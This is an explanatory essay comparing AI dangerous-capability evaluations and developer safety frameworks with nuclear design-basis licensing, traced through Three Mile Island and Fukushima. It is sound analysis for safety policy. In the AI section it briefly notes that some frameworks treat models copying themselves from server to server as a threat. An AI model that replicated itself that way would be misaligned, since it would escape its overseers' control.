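# Dangerous-capability evaluations of AI compared with design-basis events in nuclear engineering

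## What design-basis events and dangerous-capability evaluations are

A design-basis event is a postulated accident or natural hazard that a nuclear plant's owner must show the plant can withstand before a regulator will license it. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Nuclear engineers have worked from lists of design-basis events for more than half a century. AI companies began to publish comparable lists in September 2023, and twelve had done so by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, which evaluates AI models.

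In both fields, experts list in advance the ways things could go badly wrong, then check the reactor or the model against each entry. The results bear on whether it goes into use. The nuclear industry has done this for much longer, and has had serious accidents that were not on the list, including Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. If AI evaluation works the way reactor licensing does, which is less certain than it looks, it may have the same weakness, and some of the nuclear remedies may also apply.

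### How a power reactor can harm the public

A power reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds by inserting control rods, but the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep releasing energy as they decay. Engineers call this decay heat. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts it at roughly 7% of the reactor's previous power immediately after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70. The nuclear engineer Touran (2011) puts the figure below 1% within a day. In a large plant with 3,000 megawatts of heat output, 1% is still 30 megawatts, and removing that heat usually takes pumps, which usually need electricity.

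If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel overheats. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014), a study ordered by the US Congress, describes what happens next. Hot metal in the core reacts with water and produces hydrogen, which can explode. The damaged fuel releases radioactive material. In the most extreme cases, the fuel melts, flows to the bottom of the steel reactor vessel and melts through it onto the concrete floor of the containment, the structure around the reactor built to keep radioactive material in. The public is harmed when that material escapes. The National Research Council concluded that without any electrical power, operators would have a few hours at most to restore cooling and instruments before the core was damaged.

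### One flood wall

Take an imaginary plant on a coast. Its emergency generators, which drive the cooling pumps if the electricity grid fails, stand in a low building near the shore. The designers study past storms and settle on a flood of 5 metres above normal sea level as the worst that the plant must handle. They build a wall 6 metres high. (Real walls can be much higher. Course slides on the IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), the design standard of the International Atomic Energy Agency, show an 18-metre tsunami embankment under construction at the Hamaoka plant in Japan.)

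The 5-metre flood is a design-basis event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary has separate entries for accidents (*Design-basis accident*) and for events such as earthquakes and floods (*Design-basis phenomena*). Under both definitions, the plant must withstand the event without losing the systems that protect public health and safety.

*Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a plant's design bases as including the values "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". For natural hazards, US regulators expect designers to consider the most severe event on record for the site and its region, with extra allowance for the shortness and inaccuracy of the records. This still leaves room for judgement, which can be wrong. *Going Beyond the "Design-Basis Event"* (2012), a post on the environmental-law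 blog Legal Planet, reports that the planner of the New Orleans flood defences left some historic hurricanes out of the calculations as outliers.

An acceptance criterion is a measurable limit that an analysis or test must stay within to pass. For the coastal plant, it might be that a 5-metre flood leaves no more than 10 centimetres of water on the generator-room floor. Analysts calculate the depth and compare it with the limit. Their assumptions must be pessimistic. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design and Analysis Requirements*, as they stood in July 2026, the analysis of a design-basis accident may count only on equipment with a formal safety classification and on human actions that the rules cover, so it could not count on a spare pump without that classification.

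The safety margin is the distance between the condition that a system has been shown to withstand and the condition at which it fails. Here it is 1 metre, because the analysis covers a flood of 5 metres and the sea comes over the wall at 6. What happens at 6 metres matters as much as the size of the margin. The generators are dry at 5.9 metres, but at 6.1 the sea pours into the low ground behind the wall and may flood all of them together. Engineers use the term "cliff edge" for a point where slightly worse conditions produce a much worse outcome. The IAEA standard calls for margins large enough to avoid cliff edges. It requires margins even against hazards more severe than the design basis for the equipment that forms the last barrier to a large release of radioactivity.

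A beyond-design-basis event is more severe than, or different in kind from, those the plant was designed to withstand. The IAEA glossary's definition mentions only severity, while the National Research Council's broader one includes any accident that the design criteria did not anticipate. A 7-metre flood is beyond the design basis because it is more severe than the listed flood. A large water main bursting on the landward side of the wall would be different in kind. It would flood the generators from behind, and the wall would hold the water in. The wall's 1-metre margin protects only against the sea, so a higher wall would not help.

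People also misunderstand how much protection a design basis provides. A "100-year storm" means a 1% chance of flooding every year, but according to Legal Planet, towns often grow up behind levees that can hold one back because residents take the phrase to mean a century of safety. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one such flood in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%.

### One biological-weapons scenario

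An AI model is software that answers questions, writes programs and, increasingly, carries out long tasks by itself. How dangerous it is depends on what people can do with its help and on what it may do unaided. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), defines a skill as dangerous, rather than just impressive, if it substantially lowers one of the obstacles on a plausible pathway to harm. Testers therefore need to identify a pathway before they can design a test.

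A threat scenario describes a route to harm, stating who acts, what steps they take and how the model helps them. For example, a few people with undergraduate training in biology might want to cause an outbreak with a known pathogen, which they would have to obtain, produce and release. Without help they get stuck at production, because their laboratory work keeps failing and they cannot tell why. The model takes the place of the experienced colleague they lack. Meta's published policy includes a scenario of this sort, in which small cells of people with low or moderate skill carry out complex biological work.

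In a dangerous-capability evaluation for this scenario, evaluators could recruit volunteers with a similar background, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and have biologists grade each group's performance on a safe substitute task. Developers call the difference between the groups' results "uplift". In cheaper evaluations, evaluators put written questions to the model and compare its answers with experts' answers. Whatever the format, CSIS recommends that evaluators state the harmful outcome, the actor and their existing resources, the bottleneck the model removes, and the obstacles that remain.

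The last item on that list is easy to neglect. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In another, 153 participants did laboratory work, and access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages. Both results bear on the same scenario, but a developer who ran only the written test would be more worried than one who ran only the laboratory trial.

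A developer's evaluation suite is the full set of dangerous-capability evaluations it runs on a model. The results inform a judgement about whether the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, as METR quotes it, is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices in creating known threats, measured against the tools available in 2021. A safeguard is a measure that prevents or limits harm from a capable model. Examples include filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

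A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capability thresholds it will watch for, how it will test for them, and what it will do when a model reaches one. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine contained capability thresholds and nine set out conditions for halting a model's deployment. The most common threats were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers also listed large-scale manipulation, or models that copy themselves from server to server.

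### Two claims about the comparison

People who compare AI evaluations with a reactor's design basis may be making either of two claims, and evidence for one does not support the other.

The *certification claim* is that the evaluation suite plays the same role for an AI model as the design basis plays for a reactor. A reactor must meet the criteria for the listed events to be licensed, and a regulator can refuse the licence. For the claim to hold, the suite's results would have to settle, or come close to settling, whether a model goes into use and with what safeguards. Some frameworks appear to give the results this role. OpenAI, for example, undertakes not to deploy a model that has reached a High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risk. But these policies began as voluntary commitments, and the companies choose the thresholds, run most of the tests and revise the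 documents themselves. California's Senate Bill 53 now obliges large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but this is a weaker constraint than a licence because each developer writes its own framework.

The two procedures also measure different things. The flood analysis takes the flood as given and examines the wall. A dangerous-capability evaluation examines the model's power to do harm, which is more like measuring how high the sea can rise. The safeguards correspond to the wall. When a model reaches a threshold, its developer must strengthen the safeguards, but the model has not failed in the way that a plant with a flooded generator room has. The closest counterpart to a design basis may therefore be the combination of threat scenarios, thresholds and safeguard tests, of which the evaluation suite is only one part. How much this difference matters depends on how thresholds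 are set and tested in practice.

The *attention claim* is that a fixed list draws attention away from cases outside it. "Fixed" here means settled at the time of judgement, since both regulators and companies revise their lists between judgements. If a licence or a product launch depends on the listed cases, staff time and money go to those cases. People who hear that the plant or the model passed then take the result for a general verdict. Legal Planet makes both complaints about reactors, saying that planning around design-basis events does not encourage planning for the unexpected and that outsiders may conclude that the facility is free of risk.

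This can happen without dishonesty or error. Suppose that 5 metres was the right figure for the coastal plant, the calculations were correct and the inspectors were honest. The wall performs as they said it would, but the burst main still floods the generators, and no one had studied the pipe because no acceptance criterion covered it. Similarly, the biology trial may have recruited the right volunteers, given them every incentive to succeed, and correctly found that the model didn't help them. That finding has no bearing on a scenario without a malicious user. Complaints that a company's tests are too easy or run for show may be justified, but they are separate from the claim about attention, which would still apply if the company tested the same scenarios better.

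A list can also omit events that happen fairly often, such as burst water mains. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the Japanese parliament's investigation of Fukushima, told the National Research Council's committee that the difficulty lay less in estimating rare events than in identifying unrecognised events that are not rare.

The same committee found that four decades of analysis and operating experience had shown accidents beyond the design basis to dominate the risk of core damage. This finding does not by itself support the attention claim, because it would also be true of a good list. If engineers deal thoroughly with every accident on the list, most of the remaining risk must come from unlisted accidents, however carefully anyone has looked for them. Evidence for the claim has to show that people could have examined an unlisted case and that the list was part of the reason they did not.

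A list also directs attention to things that people would otherwise neglect. Without the 5-metre flood on the list, there might have been no wall. The useful comparison is therefore between a list alone and a list with something added to it, and nuclear regulators have already begun adding to theirs. The IAEA's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination* (2024) covers the ability of new plants to withstand accidents more severe than the design basis or involving additional failures. The Code of Federal Regulations now requires applicants under its newer licensing route to search systematically for ways a plant could fail, and to use what they find when choosing the events they analyse.

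## 1950s to 1979: Licensing reactors against a fixed list of accidents

American regulators relied on distance before they relied on lists. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the government's reactors and would later license private ones, set up a panel of outside experts to review reactor safety. The panel, led by the physicist Edward Teller, proposed a formula for the empty zone that a reactor needed around it. Bartel (2016) gives the formula in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, an NRC history:

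radius in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

The required distance in miles was one hundredth of the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts, so a 250-megawatt reactor needed 5 miles. The panel defended this caution by saying that nobody knew enough to recommend a shorter distance. But even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington State where the government made plutonium, some of the circles of empty land extended past the site boundary. A plant with 3,000 megawatts of heat output would have needed 17 miles in every direction, which is farther than the 10 miles between Three Mile Island and Harrisburg, the capital of Pennsylvania.

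General Electric, which ran Hanford for the government, tried to work out probabilities instead. In 1953 its statistics director there suggested treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the chance of each, and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its staff could not think of all the ways a reactor might fail, and its statisticians knew little about reactors.

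The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) the job of both promoting the industry and protecting the public from it. The agency had little operating experience and several different reactor designs to assess, so it judged each application separately, as Walker and Wellock (2010) recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*. In 1956 the chairman of its advisory committee told Congress that deciding whether the hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

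### The maximum credible accident

The judgement came to focus on the worst accidents that experts found believable. A designer postulated a "maximum credible accident" and showed that the plant could withstand it. In Bartel's examples, designers had to provide for a loss of grid power, which was credible, but could ignore a meteor strike, which was possible but not credible. Regulators later renamed maximum credible accidents "design-basis accidents". The NRC's list includes a major rupture of the reactor's cooling system, the ejection of a control rod and the stoppage of a main coolant pump.

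A bounding case is an accident so severe that a plant which survives it should also survive anything milder. It was attractive because nobody had to know how likely it was, and attempts to find out had gone badly. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated for Congress that an accident in which the coolant escaped and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed could kill 3,400 people. The AEC polled experts, who put the odds at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but it admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that a 1965 update, which the AEC did not publish, found worse consequences because reactors had become larger. One estimate of the probability was one major accident in 500 years of operation, while another was between one in 100 million and one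 in 10 quadrillion.

A strong containment seemed to make such numbers unnecessary. Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, recalled the reasoning of the time: "The consequence of even the worst accident was zero." That confidence ended in 1966, when experts reviewing two large proposed plants realised that a melting core might have enough energy to breach the containment. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling to keep the core from melting.

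General Electric argued for making the emergency cooling so redundant that a meltdown would no longer be credible, and an AEC task force agreed. The AEC also moved its safety research away from the behaviour of molten cores and towards tests of emergency cooling. An industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, said research into extreme accidents was unnecessary because "a major meltdown would not be permitted to occur". This episode fits the attention claim well, because confidence in the design basis became a reason to do less research on what happens when it fails.

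### The large-break accident, step by step

The emergency cooling had to handle the large-break loss-of-coolant accident. In a pressurised water reactor, the type at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which stops it boiling. If a main pipe breaks, the pressure collapses, much of the water turns to steam, and the core can lose its cooling within seconds.

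The AEC began contentious public hearings on emergency cooling in January 1972 and issued its rule two years later. The calculation method, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix K to Part 50*, starts with assumptions that overstate the reactor's heat. The analyst assumes that the reactor has been running at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for instrument error, with the least favourable distribution of heat in the core. After shutdown, the fuel is assumed to give off 1.2 times the decay heat in the industry's 1971 standard. Together, the two multipliers raise the decay heat by about 22%. If decay heat starts at 7% of power, a 3,000-megawatt reactor has roughly 257 megawatts to remove in the calculation, instead of 210.

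The analyst must then assume that the largest pipe in the cooling system snaps instantly and water pours from both ends. (At Three Mile Island, the pipes leaving the reactor were 36 inches across.) The analyst must also try smaller breaks and lengthwise splits, and vary how fast the water escapes.

The pumps and tanks of the emergency core cooling system (ECCS) now send water towards the core, but the analyst must assume "the most damaging single failure of ECCS equipment". If losing one particular pump would do the most harm, the analyst assumes that pump has failed. In *Supplemental View*, a statement attached to the official report on Three Mile Island, Pigford pointed out that the test was more demanding than the name "single failure" suggests. The applicant had to assume at least three failures: the initial break, the loss of either the outside or the on-site power supply, and the failure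 of the most important remaining active component.

The assumptions remain pessimistic as the vessel refills. The analyst must assume that emergency water injected in the first phase is lost through the break until the escaping steam can no longer carry it away. If water then rises through the core at less than an inch per second, the analyst may assume that only steam cools the core. The NRC counts about 40 required or acceptable features in this method, which was originally the only one it allowed. Applicants may now use a realistic model instead if they account for its uncertainty.

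Finally, the analyst compares the results with five acceptance criteria, which are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*:

- The cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tube around the fuel, gets no hotter than 2,200°F (about 1,200°C).
- Oxidation consumes no more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point.
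- The cladding produces no more than 1% of the hydrogen that it would if all the metal around the fuel reacted.
- The core keeps a shape that water can still cool.
- Cooling continues for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

The temperature limit is close to the point where the reaction between hot cladding and water can begin to damage the fuel rods and produce hydrogen. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission, put that point at roughly 2,200°F. The reaction also gives off heat, which makes the cladding even hotter. Such limits depend on research, and the NRC later proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems (ECCS) Cladding Acceptance Criteria* because researchers had found more ways for cladding to become brittle.

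Two features of the rule mattered in 1979. Analysts had to consider breaks of different sizes, but the stated purpose was to make sure they had found the most severe one. They also had to assume an equipment failure, so a plant could meet every criterion without anyone asking what would happen if the pumps worked and an operator switched them off.

### Farmer's curve and the event tree

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British nuclear expert, objected that regulation by design-basis accidents was arbitrary. A regulator who sorts accidents into credible and incredible demands full protection against an accident just likely enough to count as credible, but none against one that is slightly less likely. Farmer proposed analysing a spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences.

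Farmer drew a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine-131 released on one axis and the probability of the accident on the other. A curve marked the limit of what was acceptable, and designers had to make any accident above it rarer or its release smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, that the curve allows a release of 1,000 curies (a unit of radioactivity) once in 1,000 reactor-years. If only the average release mattered, it would also allow 10,000 curies once in 10,000 reactor-years. He believed the public minded one large accident more than many small ones, so he bent the curve to make the limit stricter for large releases. In this example, it might allow 10,000 curies only once in 30,000 reactor-years.

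Using such a curve requires estimates of the probabilities. Probabilistic risk assessment traces many accident sequences and estimates the likelihood and consequences of each. Researchers have since tried to adapt it to AI. An analyst draws an event tree, which starts with something going wrong and branches at each point where a protection may work or fail. Multiplying the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each branch along a path gives the frequency of that sequence. The table shows this calculation for a very small tree with invented numbers, for a plant where small leaks happen once in 100 reactor-years and large breaks once in 10,000.

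| Starting event, per reactor-year | Do the emergency pumps start? | Do operators leave them on? | Result | Frequency, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak, 0.01 | No, 0.001 | Does not arise | Core damage | 0.00001 |
| Small leak, 0.01 | Yes, 0.999 | No, 0.01 | Core damage | 0.0000999 |
| Small leak, 0.01 | Yes, 0.999 | Yes, 0.99 | Core safe | 0.00989 |
| Large break, 0.0001 | No, 0.001 | Does not arise | Core damage | 0.0000001 |
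| Large break, 0.0001 | Yes, 0.999 | Too fast for them to intervene | Core safe | 0.0000999 |

The three paths to core damage add up to 0.00011 per reactor-year, or once in about 9,100 reactor-years. Small leaks account for nearly all of that total, and in most of those cases operators turned off working pumps. An analyst who left out the operators' actions would get a total about eleven times too low and couldn't find the mistake by checking the arithmetic. A fuller tree would also cover whether the containment holds and how much radioactivity escapes.

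The branch probabilities come from fault trees, which Bell Labs developed in 1962 for the US missile programme. A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. For example, the pumps might fail to start because the power is out, a valve is shut or the signal never arrives. The probability of the failure is roughly the sum of the causes' probabilities if any one of several rare causes is enough, and the product if several independent failures must happen together.

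It is dangerous to assume that equipment failures are independent. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts and their failures are independent, they will fail together once in a million attempts. If the same mechanic has maintained both pumps wrongly, they could fail together far more often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972 the AEC hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to try the method on real plants. The *Reactor Safety Study*, often called WASH-1400, took three years and employed more than 50 people. The team combined event trees with fault trees, took failure rates from operating records where these existed, and estimated how released material would spread and whom it would harm. AEC leaders also hoped, for political reasons, that low probabilities would make Brookhaven's casualty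 figures less alarming.

The August 1974 draft put the overall probability of an accident that melts the core at one in 17,000 per reactor-year. Wellock describes how this estimate ended the influence of the one-in-a-million figure that regulators had long had in mind. At that rate, the 72 reactors operating in the United States in 1979 would average one such accident in about 240 years, and the 1,000 reactors that some people then imagined would average one every 17 years. The analysts also concluded that most of these accidents would do less harm than people feared.

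Small breaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed most of the risk. The large pipe break, on which regulators had based much of their analysis, and sudden failure of the reactor vessel both mattered less than people had thought. Reviewers later also drew attention to transients, which are disturbances such as a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Transients happen often but become serious only if something else fails.

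Critics attacked the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study, which compared reactor accidents with air crashes and natural disasters. The frequency of air crashes was known from records, but the reactor figures were highly uncertain, and the summary barely indicated this. After complaints in Congress, the NRC, which had taken over regulation from the AEC, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method and recommended using it, but concluded in 1978 that the Reactor Safety Study badly understated its uncertainties. The study covered only two reactors, did not deal properly with earthquakes, fires or human error, and relied on overly optimistic assumptions about evacuation.

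In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and warned against uncritical use of the absolute numbers. It did not reject the whole study, but Tom Murley, who later headed the NRC's reactor regulation office, recalls in the agency's short history *The Reactor Safety Study* that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff".

### Three Mile Island

Two months later, at 36 seconds past 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, several water pumps stopped in Unit 2 at Three Mile Island. They supplied the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor's cooling water. That water heated up and its pressure rose. As designed, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure, and after eight seconds the control rods dropped and stopped the chain reaction.

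The relief valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stuck open and water kept escaping. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed.

After two minutes the emergency pumps came on automatically, delivering about 1,000 gallons a minute. The operators judged how much water the system held by the level in the pressuriser, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure. The level was rising, and they had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, because they could then lose control of the pressure. So they shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

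The operators had misread the situation. As the pressure fell, water began to boil in the reactor itself, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, so the gauge rose while the core was losing coolant. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators could not tell which were important. The training simulator could not have prepared them, because its programmers had not built it to show the water level rising while the pressure fell.

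By 5:41 the operators had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking violently because they were pumping steam. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and ended the leak. By about 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been out of the water. The operators did not restore a steady flow of emergency water until 8:26. The core was probably not fully covered again until 10:30, by which time part of the fuel had melted.

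Kemeny Commission staff estimated that 44 to 63% of the zirconium cladding had oxidised, whereas the hydrogen criterion allows 1%. Fuel temperatures in the upper part of the core may have passed 4,000°F, well above the cladding limit of 2,200°F. The emergency cooling system, which the plant's owners had shown to meet these limits, was in working order. The commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the system alone.

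### Had large breaks crowded out small ones?

The Kemeny Commission traced the accident partly to regulators' and industry's focus on the worst equipment failure that could occur. Engineers had thoroughly studied the break of a huge pipe. The commissioners wrote that "a preoccupation developed with such large-break accidents", together with a belief that anyone who could control those need not worry about lesser ones.

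This was a mistake, they explained, because a large break happens so fast that automatic equipment must do everything, while a small one develops slowly, gives confusing readings and leaves people time to intervene, whether correctly or not. A large break may therefore be the worst case for the pumps but not for the operators. Roger Mattson, who directed systems safety at the NRC, testified that people had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so that leaving him out of an analysis seemed conservative.

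Pigford, who chaired the nuclear engineering department at the University of California, Berkeley, sat on the commission and broadly supported its conclusions, but he rejected the suggestion that small breaks had gone unstudied. The possibility of such an accident, he wrote, "was known and had been analyzed and predicted". He also disputed the commission's use of hydrogen as an example. During licensing, the owner and the NRC had agreed that hydrogen would not build up significantly in the containment for weeks after a large break. At Three Mile Island, enough accumulated within 10 hours to burn or explode. The commission blamed the emphasis on large breaks for the discrepancy. Pigford replied that an analysis of a break of any size would predict a great deal of hydrogen if the cooling water were cut as much as it was in the accident.

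He was right, and the rule did require analysts to consider a range of break sizes. But an analysis could still be of little help to the people who needed it. In 1978 Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied the reactor, analysed one kind of small break. The plant's operating company misinterpreted the analysis and wrote its mistake into the emergency procedure that the operators had during the accident.

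Pigford and his colleagues disagreed less than it seems, since he agreed that nobody had paid enough attention to the operators' ability to defeat the safety systems. The design basis included a small leak, but not a small leak with the pumps turned down. Rasmussen's team had missed this combination too. They had identified small breaks as a major danger, but Bartel notes that their analysis of a pressurised water reactor contained no sequence in which operators misread a gauge and shut off pumps they needed.

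The commission also argued that, by the *Reactor Safety Study*'s figures, an accident like this one should have been expected within the 400 reactor-years of US operation before 1979. But the study estimated one core melt in 17,000 reactor-years, which gives only about a 2% chance of one in that time. The argument makes more sense for small leaks in general, which the study treated as much more frequent.

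Plenty of evidence for the attention claim shows that people could have examined the neglected case. In the late 1960s General Electric told the AEC that its design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. Operators cut back the emergency water because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at 9% power and nothing serious followed. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the fuel might well have been damaged, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. It sent none in the 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident.

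However, the memorandum is weak evidence that the list kept anyone from looking. People had examined the case and written down what was wrong, but the warning got lost between departments, which could have happened under any system of regulation.

A dispute over instruments is better evidence. By 1975 the NRC was considering requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose accidents. The Atomic Industrial Forum opposed the requirement, arguing in part that the instruments would cover accidents beyond the design basis, and it was still not in force in 1979. During the accident, operators could not see the full range of temperatures in the core. Pigford thought the commission had described this unfairly, because the plant's instruments had enough range but the control room displayed too little of it. Even on his account, the industry had cited the design basis as a reason not to require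 instruments for accidents beyond it.

The classification of equipment had a similar effect, because regulators concentrated their reviews on items labeled "safety-related". Neither the relief valve nor the backup valve behind it had the label, because the presence of each was taken as a reason not to label the other. Relief valves of this kind had already stuck open nine times at plants with the same make of reactor.

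### What the design basis achieved

Equipment installed because of the list also limited the harm. The containment, which was designed to hold the steam from a large break, withstood a hydrogen burn that raised the pressure inside by 28 pounds per square inch. Between 13 and 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while millions of curies stayed in the plant. As an example of a health projection, the commission gave 0.7 extra cancer deaths among the 2 million people living within 50 miles, which means about even odds of none. It judged the main health effect to be severe but short-lived mental stress. The financial damage was much larger, at an estimated cost of at least $1 billion.

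Pigford thought this vindicated the practice of building several independent barriers. The outcome also shows that protection designed for one accident can work in another. Nobody had designed the containment for this sequence of events, but it only had to hold pressure and radioactive material, whatever had released them.

It is less certain that the containment building would have held in a full meltdown. The commission's staff calculated that the building and the bedrock under it would very probably have kept most of the radioactivity in. They had not considered further operator mistakes or weak points where pipes and cables pass through the walls, and the result applied only to that site. The commissioners wrote that they were approaching "the limits of our engineering knowledge" about the behaviour of molten fuel, concrete, steel and water. They urged prompt research into accidents that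 severely damage the core. The AEC had moved its money away from a closely related subject a decade earlier.

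## 1979 to 2019: Rules and stress tests for reactor accidents outside the list

After the Three Mile Island accident, an inquiry published as the Rogovin Report advised the NRC to lengthen its list of design-basis accidents. The NRC left the list unchanged and, over the next three decades, wrote separate rules one at a time for particular accidents outside it. *The Near-Term Task Force Review of Insights from the Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident* (Miller, Cubbage and colleagues, 2011) traces this history. Six members of the NRC's staff wrote it after the agency asked them, within weeks of Fukushima, whether its rules needed to change.

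Regulators were already considering accidents outside the list in the early 1970s, when the AEC began asking what would happen if an ordinary disturbance required a shutdown and the control rods did not go in. They eventually wrote a regulation for this accident but did not add it to the list. Three Mile Island then led to about 120 actions at each plant, some inside the design basis and some outside it. The NRC had chosen some of these actions without a structured review, and it later removed those that brought little benefit. It also encouraged owners to search for weaknesses with probabilistic risk assessment and to write guidelines for managing an accident once the fuel has begun to melt, but it did not require existing plants to do either.

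Regulators often treated protection against the listed accidents, the design basis, as the level the law required, and any further protection as an enhancement. A new rule requiring an enhancement typically had to improve safety substantially and justify its cost.

### How long a plant can last without power

One of these rules covers station blackout, in which a plant loses all alternating current from both the grid and its emergency generators. Most pumps, fans and motor-driven valves stop, but batteries can still power the instruments and controls, and some plants have a pump driven by the reactor's own steam. This 1988 NRC rule requires each plant to keep its core cool and its containment intact through a blackout of a specified length, called the coping time. The term also applies more generally to how long any system stays safe after it loses a protection.

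Four factors determine the required coping time: how many emergency generators a plant has, how reliable they are, how often the grid is likely to fail and how long power would probably take to restore. To take invented numbers, suppose the grid fails once in 20 reactor-years and all the emergency generators then fail once in 1,000 attempts. A blackout would happen once in 20,000 reactor-years. If crews restored power within four hours in nine blackouts out of ten, a blackout would outlast a four-hour coping time once in 200,000 reactor-years. The NRC's method could give a coping time of 2 to 16 hours, and the result for every operating plant was between 4 and 8.

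The multiplication is valid only if the event that cuts off grid power does not also affect the generators. The guidance covered high winds and heavy snow as causes of grid failure, but not earthquakes or floods. It also did not cover the damage that the event that brought down the power lines could do to the plant itself. Suppose that once in 2,000 reactor-years the imaginary coastal plant faces a flood that disables both the power lines and the generators for days. That flood alone would cause blackouts longer than four hours a hundred times as often as everything in the calculation.

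The blackout rule also did not require plants to cool their spent fuel or to keep the seals on the main coolant pumps from leaking, and it did not deal with the hydrogen that an overheated core produces. The equipment used to comply with the rule did not have to meet the quality standards that apply to equipment for design-basis accidents.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC required plants to prepare for losing a large area to fire or explosion. Under the guidance, owners had to store the emergency equipment more than 91 metres from anything that the same fire or explosion might destroy. They needed only enough equipment for one reactor and did not have to protect it from floods or earthquakes. The distance was sensible protection against an aircraft crash, but a flood might submerge the equipment along with the rest of the plant.

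Miller and colleagues also found that the NRC's inspectors and licensing reviewers gave less attention to the rules for unlisted accidents than to the design basis. They gave little to the industry's voluntary measures, because there were no requirements to inspect against. This is better evidence for the attention claim than most of what came out of Three Mile Island, because the staff knew about severe accidents and had read decades of research on them, yet the list still determined what they checked.

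The 1986 Chernobyl accident, in which a reactor exploded, began during a test of a safety provision. If the plant lost outside power, the emergency generators would need about a minute to take over. The staff wanted to know whether the turbine could drive the cooling pumps in the meantime as it slowed down. The planners had treated this as an electrical test and paid little attention to how it might affect the reactor. The National Research Council attributes the accident to an unstable design and a series of inappropriate operator actions.

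### Fukushima's design-basis tsunami

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) included a tsunami in the design basis of its Fukushima Daiichi plant. There was no guideline for choosing one at the time, so the company used historical records. According to TEPCO, it took the highest water level measured after the 1960 earthquake in Chile, 3.122 metres above the local reference level.

In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for assessing tsunamis. According to a chronology in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, TEPCO then raised the plant's defences to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres. In 2006 the company published a trial analysis of tsunami probabilities, and the regulator's revised guide on earthquakes explicitly described the danger from tsunamis. TEPCO left tsunamis out of its March 2008 interim report under the revised guide, deferring them to the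 final version. Later that year it received a draft paper on the Jogan tsunami of the year 869. In November 2010 TEPCO still took 5.7 metres as the highest possible wave and concluded that it had confirmed the safety of its plants.

The earthquake was also bigger than the authorities thought possible. As the National Research Council recounts, the official hazard map of 2005 gave a maximum magnitude of 7.7 to 8.0 off this coast, and the earthquake of 11 March 2011 measured 9.0. The scale is logarithmic:

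magnitude = ⅔ × log₁₀(seismic moment) − 6.0

The seismic moment, measured in newton-metres, combines the area of the fault that breaks, the distance it slips and the stiffness of the rock. Each extra unit of magnitude means a moment about 32 (10^1.5) times as large.

The mistake came partly from how earthquakes were measured. Older magnitude scales flatten out at around 8, and by one calculation this same earthquake comes to only 8.2 on such a scale. The hazard map also divided the region into zones without accounting for the possibility that a single rupture could cross from one zone into another. Two studies, published in 2007 and 2008, had already warned that a magnitude 9 earthquake could happen wherever one of the Earth's plates slides beneath another, as one does off Japan.

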